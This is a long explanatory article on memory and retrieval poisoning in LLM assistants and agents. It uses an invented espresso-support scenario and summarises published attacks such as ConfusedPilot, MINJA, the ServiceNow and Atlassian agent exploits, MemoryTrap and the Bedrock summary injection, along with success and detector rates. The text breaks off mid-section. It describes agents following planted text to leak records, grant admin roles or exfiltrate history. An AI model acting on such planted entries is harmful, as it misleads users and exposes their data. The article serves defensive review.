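# Preventing Memory and Retrieval Poisoning in LLM Applications: User Scoping, Provenance and Permission Changes

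## How an LLM application stores and retrieves what it knows

Memory and retrieval poisoning means planting text in a store that a large language model (LLM) application later searches to answer users. The planted text may be a false claim, a forged policy or an instruction aimed at the model. It takes effect later, often in the session of someone other than its writer. The same store can also expose text to users who have no right to see it. Both problems result from how these applications store and retrieve information.

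An LLM acquires its general knowledge in training, after which its weights normally stay fixed. It has no access to a company's manuals or last week's complaints unless the application puts them into the prompt. The usual way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a store of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Corrected or forged text in the store can therefore change the next answer without any retraining.

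For example, an invented company sells espresso machines and runs a support assistant on such a store. Dana, a customer, files tickets, and Ravi, a support worker, answers them. Mei administers refunds and can query everything. The same store holds tickets, manuals and whatever the assistant has saved from earlier conversations, and the assistant searches it on behalf of all three people.

### From a document to a prompt

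The company has a twelve-page refund manual that only administrators may open. A loading program extracts the text and splits it into chunks, which are usually a few hundred words long. At 200 words each, the manual's 6,000 words make thirty chunks. The program splits the text because a prompt has limited room, and because a search that returns only whole manuals is little help to someone who needs one paragraph. Many loaders overlap neighbouring chunks by a sentence or two, so that a rule split between two chunks still appears whole in at least one.

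An embedding model, usually a separate neural network from the LLM, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred to a few thousand numbers that represents the text. The model is trained to place texts of similar meaning close together, so "Can I send this back?" and "return policy" should have nearby embeddings even though they share no words. The loader saves each embedding with the chunk's text and some metadata, such as a file name and a date, in a vector store, a database that returns the items nearest to a query.

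The metadata contain only what the loader puts there. If the refund manual has an access list on the company's file server, and the loader copies the text but not the list, the store will hold thirty chunks of a restricted document with no restrictions on who can retrieve them.

When Mei types a question, the application runs it through the same embedding model, fetches the *k* nearest entries (*k* is a setting, often between three and twenty), and pastes their texts into the prompt with the developer's instructions and the question. The LLM receives all this as one run of text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the basic weaknesses of such systems, because nothing in the input's structure separates instructions from data, and the LLM can follow retrieved text that resembles an instruction. A developer can put labels around the retrieved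 passages, but the LLM receives those labels as part of the same text.

### A similarity search by hand

The common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and e is the embedding of a stored entry. The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

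To show the calculation, this example uses only two numbers per embedding. Mei asks, "When do we refund without a return?", and the question's embedding is (4, 3), whose length is √(16 + 9) = 5. The store holds three entries. One is a ticket in which Dana states, as though it were company policy, that anyone with a broken grinder gets a full refund and keeps the machine.

| Entry | Author | Who may read it | Embedding | Cosine with (4, 3) |
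|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on broken grinders | Dana | Dana, support staff, administrators | (12, 5) | (48 + 15) / (5 × 13) = 0.97 |
| Chunk of the refund manual | Mei | Administrators | (5, 12) | (20 + 36) / (5 × 13) = 0.86 |
| Cleaning guide | Ravi | Everyone | (−3, 4) | (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0 |

With *k* set to 2, the application adds Dana's ticket to Mei's prompt first and the real manual second. The author and reader columns don't affect the scores because the formula uses only two lists of numbers. If Dana types the same question, the three scores are the same, so her prompt includes a passage from a manual that only administrators may open.

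Some vector stores rank by the dot product q · e or by straight-line distance instead. When all the vectors have length 1, these give the same order as the cosine. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) also describes systems that select texts by matching keywords, following links in a graph, or combining methods. The method affects which texts count as relevant, but developers have to build a separate check for whether the user is allowed to see them.

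Comparing a question with every entry is slow when a store holds ten million of them. Large stores therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which computes the distance to only a small share of the entries and occasionally misses one of the true nearest. A widely used index for this is the HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) graph, in which each entry is a node linked to a limited number of its near neighbours. The bottom layer contains every node, and each layer above contains a smaller random selection of the nodes below it, so links near the top span long distances. The search starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the linked node closest to the question. When no move brings it closer, it drops down a layer and continues from the same node. On the bottom layer, it keeps a running list of the best candidates and returns the top *k*. Deleting an entry is awkward because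 searches may pass through its node to reach other entries.

### Agent memory

In plain RAG, the store changes when a loader runs. An agent, which is an LLM application that works through a task in several steps and calls other software along the way, can also write to the store. Agent memory is what the agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. Lin and colleagues point out that a larger context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is not the same as memory, because its contents do not automatically carry over to the next session.

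Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as three parts, (S, W, R). S is the store. W is the write function, which uses the current context to update S. R is the retrieval function, which takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. R may be the same similarity search described above, but W is new. An agent may run W because someone told it to remember something or because its model classified something as worth keeping. Someone who isn't allowed to upload documents may therefore still be able to add text to the store by talking to the assistant.

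Long-term memory comes in three kinds, in the division that Dash and colleagues use:

- Factual memory holds statements about users or the world they work in. For the support assistant: "Dana prefers to hear by email."
- Experience memory holds past actions with their outcomes: "The refund for a cracked water tank went through once Ravi had attached a photograph."
- Procedural memory holds sets of steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up, such as a routine for refunding a damaged machine.

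The last kind is the most valuable to an attacker because the agent carries out what it contains. A false step in the refund routine runs every time the agent follows the routine, for any customer, while a false fact about Dana may or may not affect her refund.

From here on, "entry" means any stored item, whether a chunk or a memory. The similarity search treats them alike.

### Who may read, and whose words they get

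The system must identify who is requesting an entry before it can decide whether to return it. A principal is a user, group or service whose identity the system has authenticated and whose rights it can look up. Dana, Ravi and Mei are principals, as are the group "administrators" and the loading program, which has its own account. An access control list (ACL) specifies which principals may read or change an item. If the refund manual's ACL contains only the group "administrators", Mei's right to read the manual depends on both the ACL and the group's membership list, which may well be stored in different systems.

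A tenant is a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate from that of others on the same system. Suppose the espresso company rents its assistant from a software firm that serves forty other shops from the same database. Each shop is a tenant, so Mei can query all of the espresso company's data but should get nothing from the other forty shops.

In an integrity failure, a reader gets what an untrusted writer planted, such as when Mei's assistant presents Dana's invented refund policy. In a confidentiality failure, a reader gets what they may not see, such as when Dana's assistant quotes the administrators' manual. Lin and colleagues define both terms a little more broadly. For them, integrity depends on whether writing and rewriting preserve the information and authority that a later decision relies on. An authorised summariser can break it without any attacker, by turning a user's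 tentative claim into an apparent fact. Confidentiality covers what someone can infer as well as what the system shows them outright.

Confidentiality can also fail without an attacker. Lin and colleagues cite the MemLeak experiments by Mudgal and colleagues, which used synthetic users and traced leaks between them to pooled retrieval, where a search over everyone's entries returned another user's. The search worked through by hand above leaks in the same way, with Dana asking an ordinary question.

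A condition on retrieval deals with this case. Lin and colleagues give each entry m a set scope(m), the principals who may currently have it, and require for every query q and every principal π that

R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m) }

where M is the whole memory at that moment. In words, whatever the search returns to a person must lie within what that person may see. The retrieval function of Dash and colleagues has only the query as its input, which is a fair description of a bare similarity search. This one also takes the principal. Under it Dana loses the manual chunk and keeps her own ticket.

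The scope test does not solve Mei's problem. Her job requires access to every ticket, so Dana's ticket passes the test and still ranks first. Checking the writer does not solve it either. Lin and colleagues ask that every entry have an authenticated source with permission to write it, and Dana meets that requirement because she is a real customer and customers may file tickets. They accept that such a check is only as good as the policy behind it, and that acting on a stored value also requires checking whether the value is true. In a shared store, each read permission Mei gains is useful, but it also increases the number of people who can put text in front of her assistant.

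Much of the research on memory poisoning considers attackers unlike Dana. Dash and colleagues, for instance, study an outsider who plants text in web pages, documents and emails that an agent will come across, and they explicitly exclude stores that several users share. Dana's attack is easier because she has an account and the ticket form writes what she enters to the store.

### What OWASP calls it

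Security reviewers often classify their findings using the ranked lists of software risks published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community. The most relevant entry in its list for LLM applications, *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, covers both leaks between groups of users who share a vector database and poisoned data, which may come from insiders, prompts or unverified data providers. In one of its scenarios, a job applicant uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a résumé telling the model to recommend them. The entry also describes embedding inversion, in which an attacker recovers a significant part of the original text from the embeddings alone, so a leaked table of embeddings can expose the contents of the documents.

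That numbering is out of date. In the new edition, released on 3 August 2026, the entry is LLM09:2026 (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's comparison of the editions, lists its scope as unchanged. The move from eighth place to ninth is little evidence about any particular system, because three quarters of the ranking came from a vote among practitioners and the rest from a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify. A shop that keeps its customers' tickets and its administrators' manuals in one store has this problem wherever the entry ranks. The new edition also widened its first entry, prompt injection (text that makes a model depart from its intended instructions), to include injections that persist in memory, so one planted ticket can reasonably fall under both entries.

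In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. According to Invicti, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools to call and memory that lasts between sessions. The relevant entry is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, describes it as the poisoning of RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour later. An overview slide in the deck, marked as a release candidate, calls the entry "Memory & Context Injection", so readers may see either name.

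An attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows why ASI06 is separate from ordinary prompt injection. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of ASI06, describes how researchers at Cisco carried it out. A developer copied a code repository and approved the installation of the packages it needed, which is routine. Malicious text in the repository reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, where it could affect behaviour in other projects and after a restart. Anthropic responded in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions to which a model gives most weight. That attack stayed on one developer's machine, but in the espresso company's store, an entry that begins with Dana can surface in Mei's session. If the assistant can issue refunds itself, her ticket belongs under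 ASI06 as well as LLM09.

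## Finding who can write what a more privileged user will read

Dana's ticket reached Mei's prompt because the ticket form writes to a store that Mei's assistant searches. To find similar routes, a reviewer needs to know who can put text into the store and whose assistant might retrieve it. Planted entries usually come in through something nobody thought worth protecting, such as a comment box, so a review that starts with sensitive documents and their access lists may miss them, though it is useful for finding leaks.

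### The ways in

Forcepoint, a security company, has listed places from which false memories can come. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* (2026), they include web pages, shared documents, support tickets, email footers, chat messages, PDFs with hidden text and knowledge base articles. The espresso company has most of these:

- **Uploaded files.** Dana can attach a PDF to a ticket. The loader extracts all its text, including any that a human reader can't see.
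- **Wiki pages.** Every employee can edit the repair wiki, so a page that Mei started may contain a trainee's paragraph.
- **Tickets and emails.** Customers need an account to file a ticket, but the support address turns any incoming email into one. Those writers need no account at all.
- **Chat.** The assistant may save something Dana tells it.
- **Feedback.** Dana can rate an answer and type a comment.
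- **Tool results.** When the assistant reads a courier's tracking page, it takes in text from whoever controls that page.
- **Saved memories.** The assistant's own entries can contain words that it took from any of the sources above.

A reviewer can check the list by working backwards from the database. Three accounts can write to the company's store: the loader, the ticket system and the assistant. The database log shows only these three writers, although thousands of customers write through them. For each account, the reviewer has to find out where its input comes from, including file names and customers' display names if those end up in the stored text.

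### How an agent comes to save something

Saved memories are harder to trace than tickets because nobody fills in a form to create one. Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, distinguished by what starts the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A direct instruction to remember something | The instruction itself, which the agent stores without further reasoning | Dana tells the assistant to remember that her repairs are free |
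| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any text that arrives while the agent works | The model's judgement of whether the text fits the policy | The policy is to keep useful facts about refunds, and Dana's ticket appears to contain one |
| Compaction of a long session | A system event, such as a full context window or the end of the session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary | Ravi finishes a morning of tickets, and the assistant saves a summary |
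| Turning a completed task into a procedure | Something in the task itself, such as a new workflow, a recovered error, a user's correction or a success | The agent's judgement that the steps are reusable | The assistant makes a refund routine out of how Ravi handled Dana's case |

A search for phrases such as "remember this" will miss much of the problem, because only an explicit instruction needs such wording. Under a standing policy, a plain false statement is enough if it looks like a fact the agent should keep. These policies are often vague, and Dash and colleagues give "save relevant or important information" as a typical one.

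An outsider can also exploit compaction by making a document long enough to fill the context window, so that the agent summarises while the planted text is still there. Repeating a claim in several places makes it more likely to end up in the summary, because the summarising model tends to give repeated claims more weight. HERMES, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, which is less than a page.

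The same content can arrive through different channels. Ravi might explicitly instruct the assistant to turn a case into a routine, or the assistant might decide to do so unprompted. Some products lack a channel. For example, OpenClaw, the other agent in the study, doesn't turn tasks into procedures. Planted entries got through every channel the study tested, though how often depended heavily on the agent.

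The reviewer should find out which channels each agent has and whose text can be in the context when a write happens. Ravi's sessions contain Dana's text because reading her tickets is his job, so a memory from one of his sessions may be attributed to him even though it contains her words.

### The writer-by-reader table

The next step is to make a table with writers as rows and readers as columns, both ordered by their rights. Each cell lists how the writer's text can get into the reader's session. In the table below, ▲ marks each cell where the writer has fewer rights than the reader.

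| Writer | Dana's session | Ravi's session | Mei's session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no account | ▲ Web pages she asks about | ▲ Emails to support, courier pages | ▲ Emails to support, web pages |
| Dana (customer) | Her own tickets and memories | ▲ Tickets, attachments, saved memories | ▲ Tickets, attachments, saved memories, feedback |
| Ravi (support) | Cleaning guide, replies to her tickets | His own notes and memories | ▲ Guides, wiki pages, ticket notes, saved routines |
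| Mei (administrator) | Published policies | Published policies, staff instructions | Refund manual, her own memories |

All six cells in which a less privileged writer could reach a more privileged reader contain at least one route. This is normal for a support tool, which exists to bring customers' words to staff. The company can't empty the cell from Dana to Mei without hiding tickets from Mei, who approves refunds, but it can decide which of the cell's four routes it needs. Mei probably needs the tickets, but there is much less reason for memories from Dana's chats to appear in Mei's sessions.

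The table leaves out other customers, who have the same rights as Dana. The assistant searches one store for everyone, so her saved memories can reach them too. A false refund rule can mislead a customer as well as an administrator.

It also shows only direct routes. Suppose the company stops Mei's assistant from searching tickets. Ravi still reads Dana's ticket, and the assistant still summarises his session. Mei's assistant later retrieves that summary, so Dana's claim reaches Mei under Ravi's name. To find routes like this, the reviewer lists what each reader's sessions write and adds those entries to the original writer's row, repeating this until a pass adds nothing new. Idan Habler, a Cisco researcher interviewed in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), calls this mixing of untrusted and trusted data "trust laundering" and considers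 it very hard to trace afterwards.

### Dana's ticket in Mei's session

Dana files her ticket on Monday, and the ticket system writes it to the store. On Thursday, Mei asks the assistant when the company gives refunds without requiring a return. Mei has permission to read every ticket, so the search includes Dana's and, as before, ranks it above the real manual. If the LLM treats the ticket as policy, Mei gets a wrong answer. If the assistant can also issue refunds, it may call the refund system with Mei's credentials. The refund system would allow the call because Mei has permission to issue refunds.

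Every check in that sequence gives the correct result, but the checks cover only Mei, not Dana, whose text determined what the assistant did. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In this problem, a program with extensive rights uses them for someone who lacks them, because that person supplied some of its input. Here the deputy is the assistant, which acts on Dana's text with Mei's rights.

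Dana might still fail, because the real manual is in the same prompt. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar conflict on Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's shared files. In the test scenario, a saleswoman at an invented clothing company writes a false report of falling jacket sales and shares it with an executive director, who also has access to the true report. In the first attempt, Copilot gave both sets of figures with a link to each document, which would have made most directors suspicious.

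The attack worked when the saleswoman's report also contained a sentence claiming priority over all other documents. Copilot then left the true report out of its answer. Another added sentence, citing privacy, made it omit the link to the false report. She needed no access to the director's other documents. The false report began to change Copilot's answers after 74 to 406 seconds, with longer waits when there were more documents on the subject. RoyChowdhury and colleagues also showed that two of their attacks could be combined. They describe how an employee might use a false answer to write a new document, which Copilot could then draw on after the saleswoman had deleted the original.

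The paper reports no fix from Microsoft. It suggests screening retrieved documents for such sentences, but notes that even a good detector will miss some. It also suggests tracking how information flows inside the model, which nobody had yet implemented. These results date from 2024, so the sentences that worked then may well fail on Copilot now.

A case at ServiceNow, whose software many companies use for internal support, is closer to Dana and Mei's. Aaron Costello, then at the security firm AppOmni, created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, then filed a ticket as that user with instructions for any AI agent that read it. When an administrator asked an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent called on a second agent that could edit records. Together they copied the text of a confidential ticket into that user's ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's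 protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send records out by email.

The agents had those powers because, by default, they run with the rights of whoever started the interaction rather than those of the ticket's author. The Hacker News (2025) reported that ServiceNow regards this as intended behaviour and has updated its documentation to explain the risk. Customers therefore have to reduce the risk themselves. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval before an agent edits records or sends email, and putting agents with different duties in separate teams so that a harmless one can't call a powerful one.

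In that test, the administrator had to direct an agent to the malicious ticket. In the espresso company's store, Mei doesn't need to know that Dana's ticket exists, because any question close enough to it in meaning will retrieve it.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates an attack that fits the cell from Dana to Ravi. MCP is a standard way to connect models to other software. An external user filed a ticket in Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product, and a support engineer processed it with a connected AI model. The model followed instructions in the ticket with the engineer's permissions and wrote internal data into the ticket, where the external user could read it. The paper treats this as a general design pattern rather than one vendor's flaw, and suggests blocking or raising alerts on tool calls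 that create or edit records.

In both attacks, the malicious text entered through the ticket and the stolen data left through it. A marked cell is therefore more dangerous when the reader's assistant can write somewhere that the original writer can read. The espresso company's assistant can do that if it posts replies to tickets, so the reviewer should also check the route from Mei back to Dana.

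### Stores that only administrators see

Reviewers often leave out systems that customers can't open, even though those systems may contain text that customers wrote. The feedback box is the simplest example. Suppose an analytics assistant summarises the comments for Mei every Friday, and nobody reads them individually. Dana, a customer, can't see the assistant and may not know it exists, but she can add text to its input at any time by submitting a comment.

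Logs can also carry one user's text to a more privileged user. The company logs conversations so that its engineers can investigate errors, and an administrator may use an LLM to search those logs. Dana's words stay in the log even if the assistant refuses to save them to memory, and deleting a saved memory may not remove them either. Lin and colleagues note that one memory can leave copies in dialogue logs, summaries, indexes, shared stores and audit records. Each of these that an assistant reads needs its own column in the table.

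Review queues need particular care. A company may sensibly hold suspicious entries in one until a person has looked at them. But if a busy reviewer asks an assistant to summarise them, the entries most likely to contain an attack go into a prompt that runs with the reviewer's permissions.

Other agents may also be able to write to an agent's memory. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, examined a toolkit for setting up agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's service for running them. The toolkit's default role gave each agent permission to use the memory of every agent in the same cloud account. Someone who took over one agent could read or poison another's memory if they had that memory's identifier. Unit 42 found the identifier in the other agent's software image, which the default role also let them download. Unit 42 reported this in November 2025, and Amazon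 Web Services (AWS) added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing only, so anyone who used them in production has to replace them. A diagram of that system would show separate agents with separate memories, so the reviewer also has to read the permission policy.

### When the writer has no account

Three more cases belong in the table's top row, where the writer is an outsider. None of them depended on a store shared by several users.

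Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that companies were using such links to tell the assistant of anyone who clicked to remember them as trusted sources, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. In 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, its researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

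This is the explicit-instruction channel, except that the words arrive in the box where the user types, so an assistant that accepts memory instructions only from its user may accept this one. Sites that publish comments carry a further risk, since an assistant that has learned to trust the site may give more weight to what strangers write on it. Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

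Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025) demonstrates the compaction channel on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. Unit 42 built a travel assistant that summarised each session and added the summary to its instructions in later sessions. An attacker persuaded the user to give the assistant a link. The linked page contained hidden text that imitated the markup of the summarising prompt, so the model treated some of the page as instructions for writing the summary. The conversation looked normal, but in later sessions the assistant sent the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

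Each user had a separate memory, which limited the damage to one person. In the espresso company's single data store, the same summary could come up for any user. Unit 42, which had left the Bedrock platform's Guardrails off, says the attack is not a vulnerability in the platform. Amazon responded that Guardrails provide effective protection when the policy against prompt attacks is turned on. Amazon did not announce a fix, so developers have to enable Guardrails themselves.

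The previous section described an attack on Claude Code that its discoverers at Cisco named MemoryTrap. It used none of the four channels, and the agent never decided to save anything. The malicious package's installation script ran with the developer's file permissions and overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of such files into its system prompt. The script also changed the developer's settings to turn automatic memory back on if the developer had disabled it. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended a source file that the developer would go on to share, and gave no warning.

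OWASP's co-lead for memory poisoning says that taking memories out of the system prompt was the right fix for that path but did not stop scripts from changing the files. Anthropic's position is that the user of the machine is fully trusted, that this trust extends to scripts running as the user, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. A reviewer who asked only what the agent might choose to remember would have missed this route, so a map of who can write to memory has to include file permissions.

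### How widely people use the technique

Researchers staged all of the cases above except the "Summarize with AI" links, so most of them show that these attacks are possible, not how often they happen. A Forcepoint researcher quoted by IT Pro calls persistent memory poisoning an emerging class of attack. Real attacks may also be hard to count. David Kasabji of the security company Conscia explains in O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026) that an assistant may act on a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in.

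Microsoft, on the other hand, considers the technique already widespread, though its evidence is weaker than that word implies. It counted attempts, whose effect varied between assistants and over time, and it didn't say how many links it examined, so the 50 prompts can't be turned into a rate. But they do show that people who aren't criminals and have no special skill will try this. Free software now generates the buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory.

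The writers Microsoft found were marketers, and Dana is more like them than like the attackers in the staged cases. She is a real customer who wants something small, and the company has given her a text box. Microsoft's count would not include anyone like her, because a false refund rule in a private ticket store doesn't show up in email links. The company would have to search its own tickets for one. It has good reason to start with the cell from Dana to Mei if the assistant can issue refunds without asking.

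## How often planted entries change later behaviour

The attack in *PoisonedRAG* (2024) made a RAG system give the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of target questions by planting five texts per question in a database of 2.68 million clean ones. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Chen, Xiang and colleagues planted entries designed to be retrieved when a query contained a trigger phrase. *SMSR* (2026) reports an end-to-end success rate of 62.6% for the AgentPoison attack.

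Dana could try something similar with five tickets. Planting a false rule in the assistant's own memory takes more steps, and most of the newer research measures those steps.

### Three rates and how to combine them

A planted memory changes behaviour only if the agent stores it, a later session retrieves it, and the model then acts on it. The overall rate is

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

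where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose Dana makes 100 attempts to plant a false refund rule. The assistant saves 80 of them, Mei's questions retrieve 40 of those 80, and Mei's assistant follows 10 of those 40. The three rates are 80%, 50% and 25%, and their product is 10%.

A paper could truthfully report any of these four numbers. A reviewer who took the 80% as the risk would overstate it eightfold. Multiplying the final 10% by 80% would understate the risk, because the 10% already accounts for the 20 attempts that the assistant never saved. The reviewer therefore has to check the denominator of each percentage and what it counts as success, since "attack success rate" means storage in some papers and final behaviour in others.

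### An ordinary user of a shared memory

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested an attacker much like Dana. Their attack, MINJA, requires only an ordinary account, so the attacker can type queries and read the answers but can't edit the memory or anyone else's queries. All users share one memory bank, where the agent saves past queries along with its reasoning. When a new query arrives, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as worked examples.

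In one version, the attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data:

1. The attacker asks a normal question about A and adds a claim that A's data is now saved under B.
2. The agent accepts the claim, looks up B, and saves the query with that reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with part of the claim removed. The agent retrieves its earlier record as an example and looks up B again.
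4. After several rounds, the claim is gone. The last record contains a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B.

A doctor who later asks about A is likely to retrieve that record, because the two questions are so similar.

Dong and colleagues tested this attack on three agents: EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital databases; RAP, a shopping agent; and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions. For each pair of victim and target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked 10 or 30 new questions about the victim.

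| Agent and data | Model | Attack queries that planted a record | Later victim queries that went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III (patients) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU (medication) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, online shop | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

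The averages are 98.2% and 76.8%. The last column already accounts for attack queries that failed to plant a record, so it is the end-to-end rate and does not need to be multiplied by the other rate.

These results depend on the memory bank being shared and starting out nearly empty. EHRAgent started with four harmless records and the other two agents with none. EHRAgent and the multiple-choice agent also saved every record without checking it. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On eICU and the online shop, it stayed above 80%. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar from patient to patient, so harmless records are more likely to be retrieved instead of the planted ones.

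Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much steeper fall in attack success. With an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six harmless records in memory, two of them about the victim, those rates fell to about 7% and 0%. They tested only one pair of patients and used only two attack queries per attempt. Their agent also compared queries by counting differing characters, which favoured records that mentioned only the victim.

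*MemPoison* (2026) reran the older attacks on memories containing 2,000 harmless entries and measured each stage separately. In a plain RAG store, the agent always stored MINJA's text but acted on it in only 45% of test queries for a personal assistant, 6% for a medical assistant and 29% for a financial assistant. Mem0, a memory system that uses an LLM to extract and rewrite facts before saving them, stored the text in 17%, 17% and 53% of attempts for the same three assistants, which acted on it in 3%, 3% and 14% of queries. Extraction often dropped or split up the chain of reasoning that MINJA needs. AgentPoison's success rate fell from between 43% and 72% in the plain store to 2% or less with Mem0.

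Rewriting is still not a defence, because the same paper introduces an attack designed to survive extraction, which succeeded 77% to 95% of the time on Mem0 and two similar systems. The espresso company can reasonably expect a copied attack to do worse in a full store than MINJA did on average, but it can't expect this of an attacker who knows which memory system it uses.

### One user's agent reading hostile content

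Dash and colleagues, whose four channels for writing to memory were described earlier, also built MPBench, a benchmark with 3,240 attack cases. Their study leaves out shared stores, so the results apply to Ravi's assistant saving something from Dana's ticket, but not to how that memory then reaches Mei.

In each case, the agent performs an ordinary task, such as handling email or files, using data that contains planted text. An LLM judge then checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction, either verbatim or reworded. In a new session, the user asks something related, and the judge checks whether the planted instruction affects the response. Dash and colleagues ran OpenClaw and HERMES on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

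| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: acted on, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Order that takes effect when the user gives a likely reply, such as "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until it enters a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
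| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Bad step in a task that becomes a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The "acted on" figure, which the paper calls a retrieval rate, measures behaviour and so combines the second and third stages. Multiplying the two figures in each row and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. For a plausible false fact, such as Dana's refund rule, the rates are 0.5% and 27%.

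Since the model was the same, this gap comes from how the agents handle memory. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and its limit for summarising is low enough that a planted text can easily trigger it. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the model sees a planted entry every time. OpenClaw's model sees saved memories only when it calls a search tool. A builder can therefore lower the risk without changing the model, although the agent may then also miss useful memories.

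Results on other models may differ. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark also put the planted text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, which many real applications don't do.

### What prompt-injection detectors miss

Dash and colleagues also tested four existing prompt injection defences on these attacks and on harmless texts. The table separates orders and repeated claims, which leave a recognisable pattern in the text, from plausible content such as false facts and invented precedents.

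| Detector | All attacks caught | Orders and repeated claims caught | Plausible content caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |

PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter LLM as its judge, did best, but it still missed more than half of the plausible content. A sentence such as "customers with a broken grinder keep the machine" contains no command, so a detector would need the company's refund policy to identify it as false. Retraining PIGuard on memory poisoning raised its detection of plausible content to 46.66%, but it then flagged 5.33% of harmless texts, and adapting PromptArmor didn't help.

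Suppose the espresso company receives 10,000 tickets a month, ten of which contain a plausible false rule. At its rates, PromptArmor would flag about 100 harmless tickets and four of the ten with false rules. Support staff could check that many, but PromptArmor would miss the other six.

Dong and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked GPT-4o to flag MINJA's queries. With a general instruction to look for any risk, it caught 123 of 135 attacks on the MIMIC-III agent but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries. With an instruction that described the patient-swapping trick, it caught 131 of the same 135 attacks but none of the 135 on the shopping agent.

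### One planted instruction over many later tasks

MPBench checks a single later session, while *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) follows a planted instruction through a whole series of tasks. The benchmark has 155 such series, called trajectories, each with 3 to 60 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Each task runs in a new session, and only memory carries the agent's earlier conversations forward. The attacker adds text to one tool result, usually in the first task, and does nothing more. One of the attacker's goals is to make the agent transfer $10 to a particular account. These trajectories also involve one user's agent reading hostile content, not several users sharing one store.

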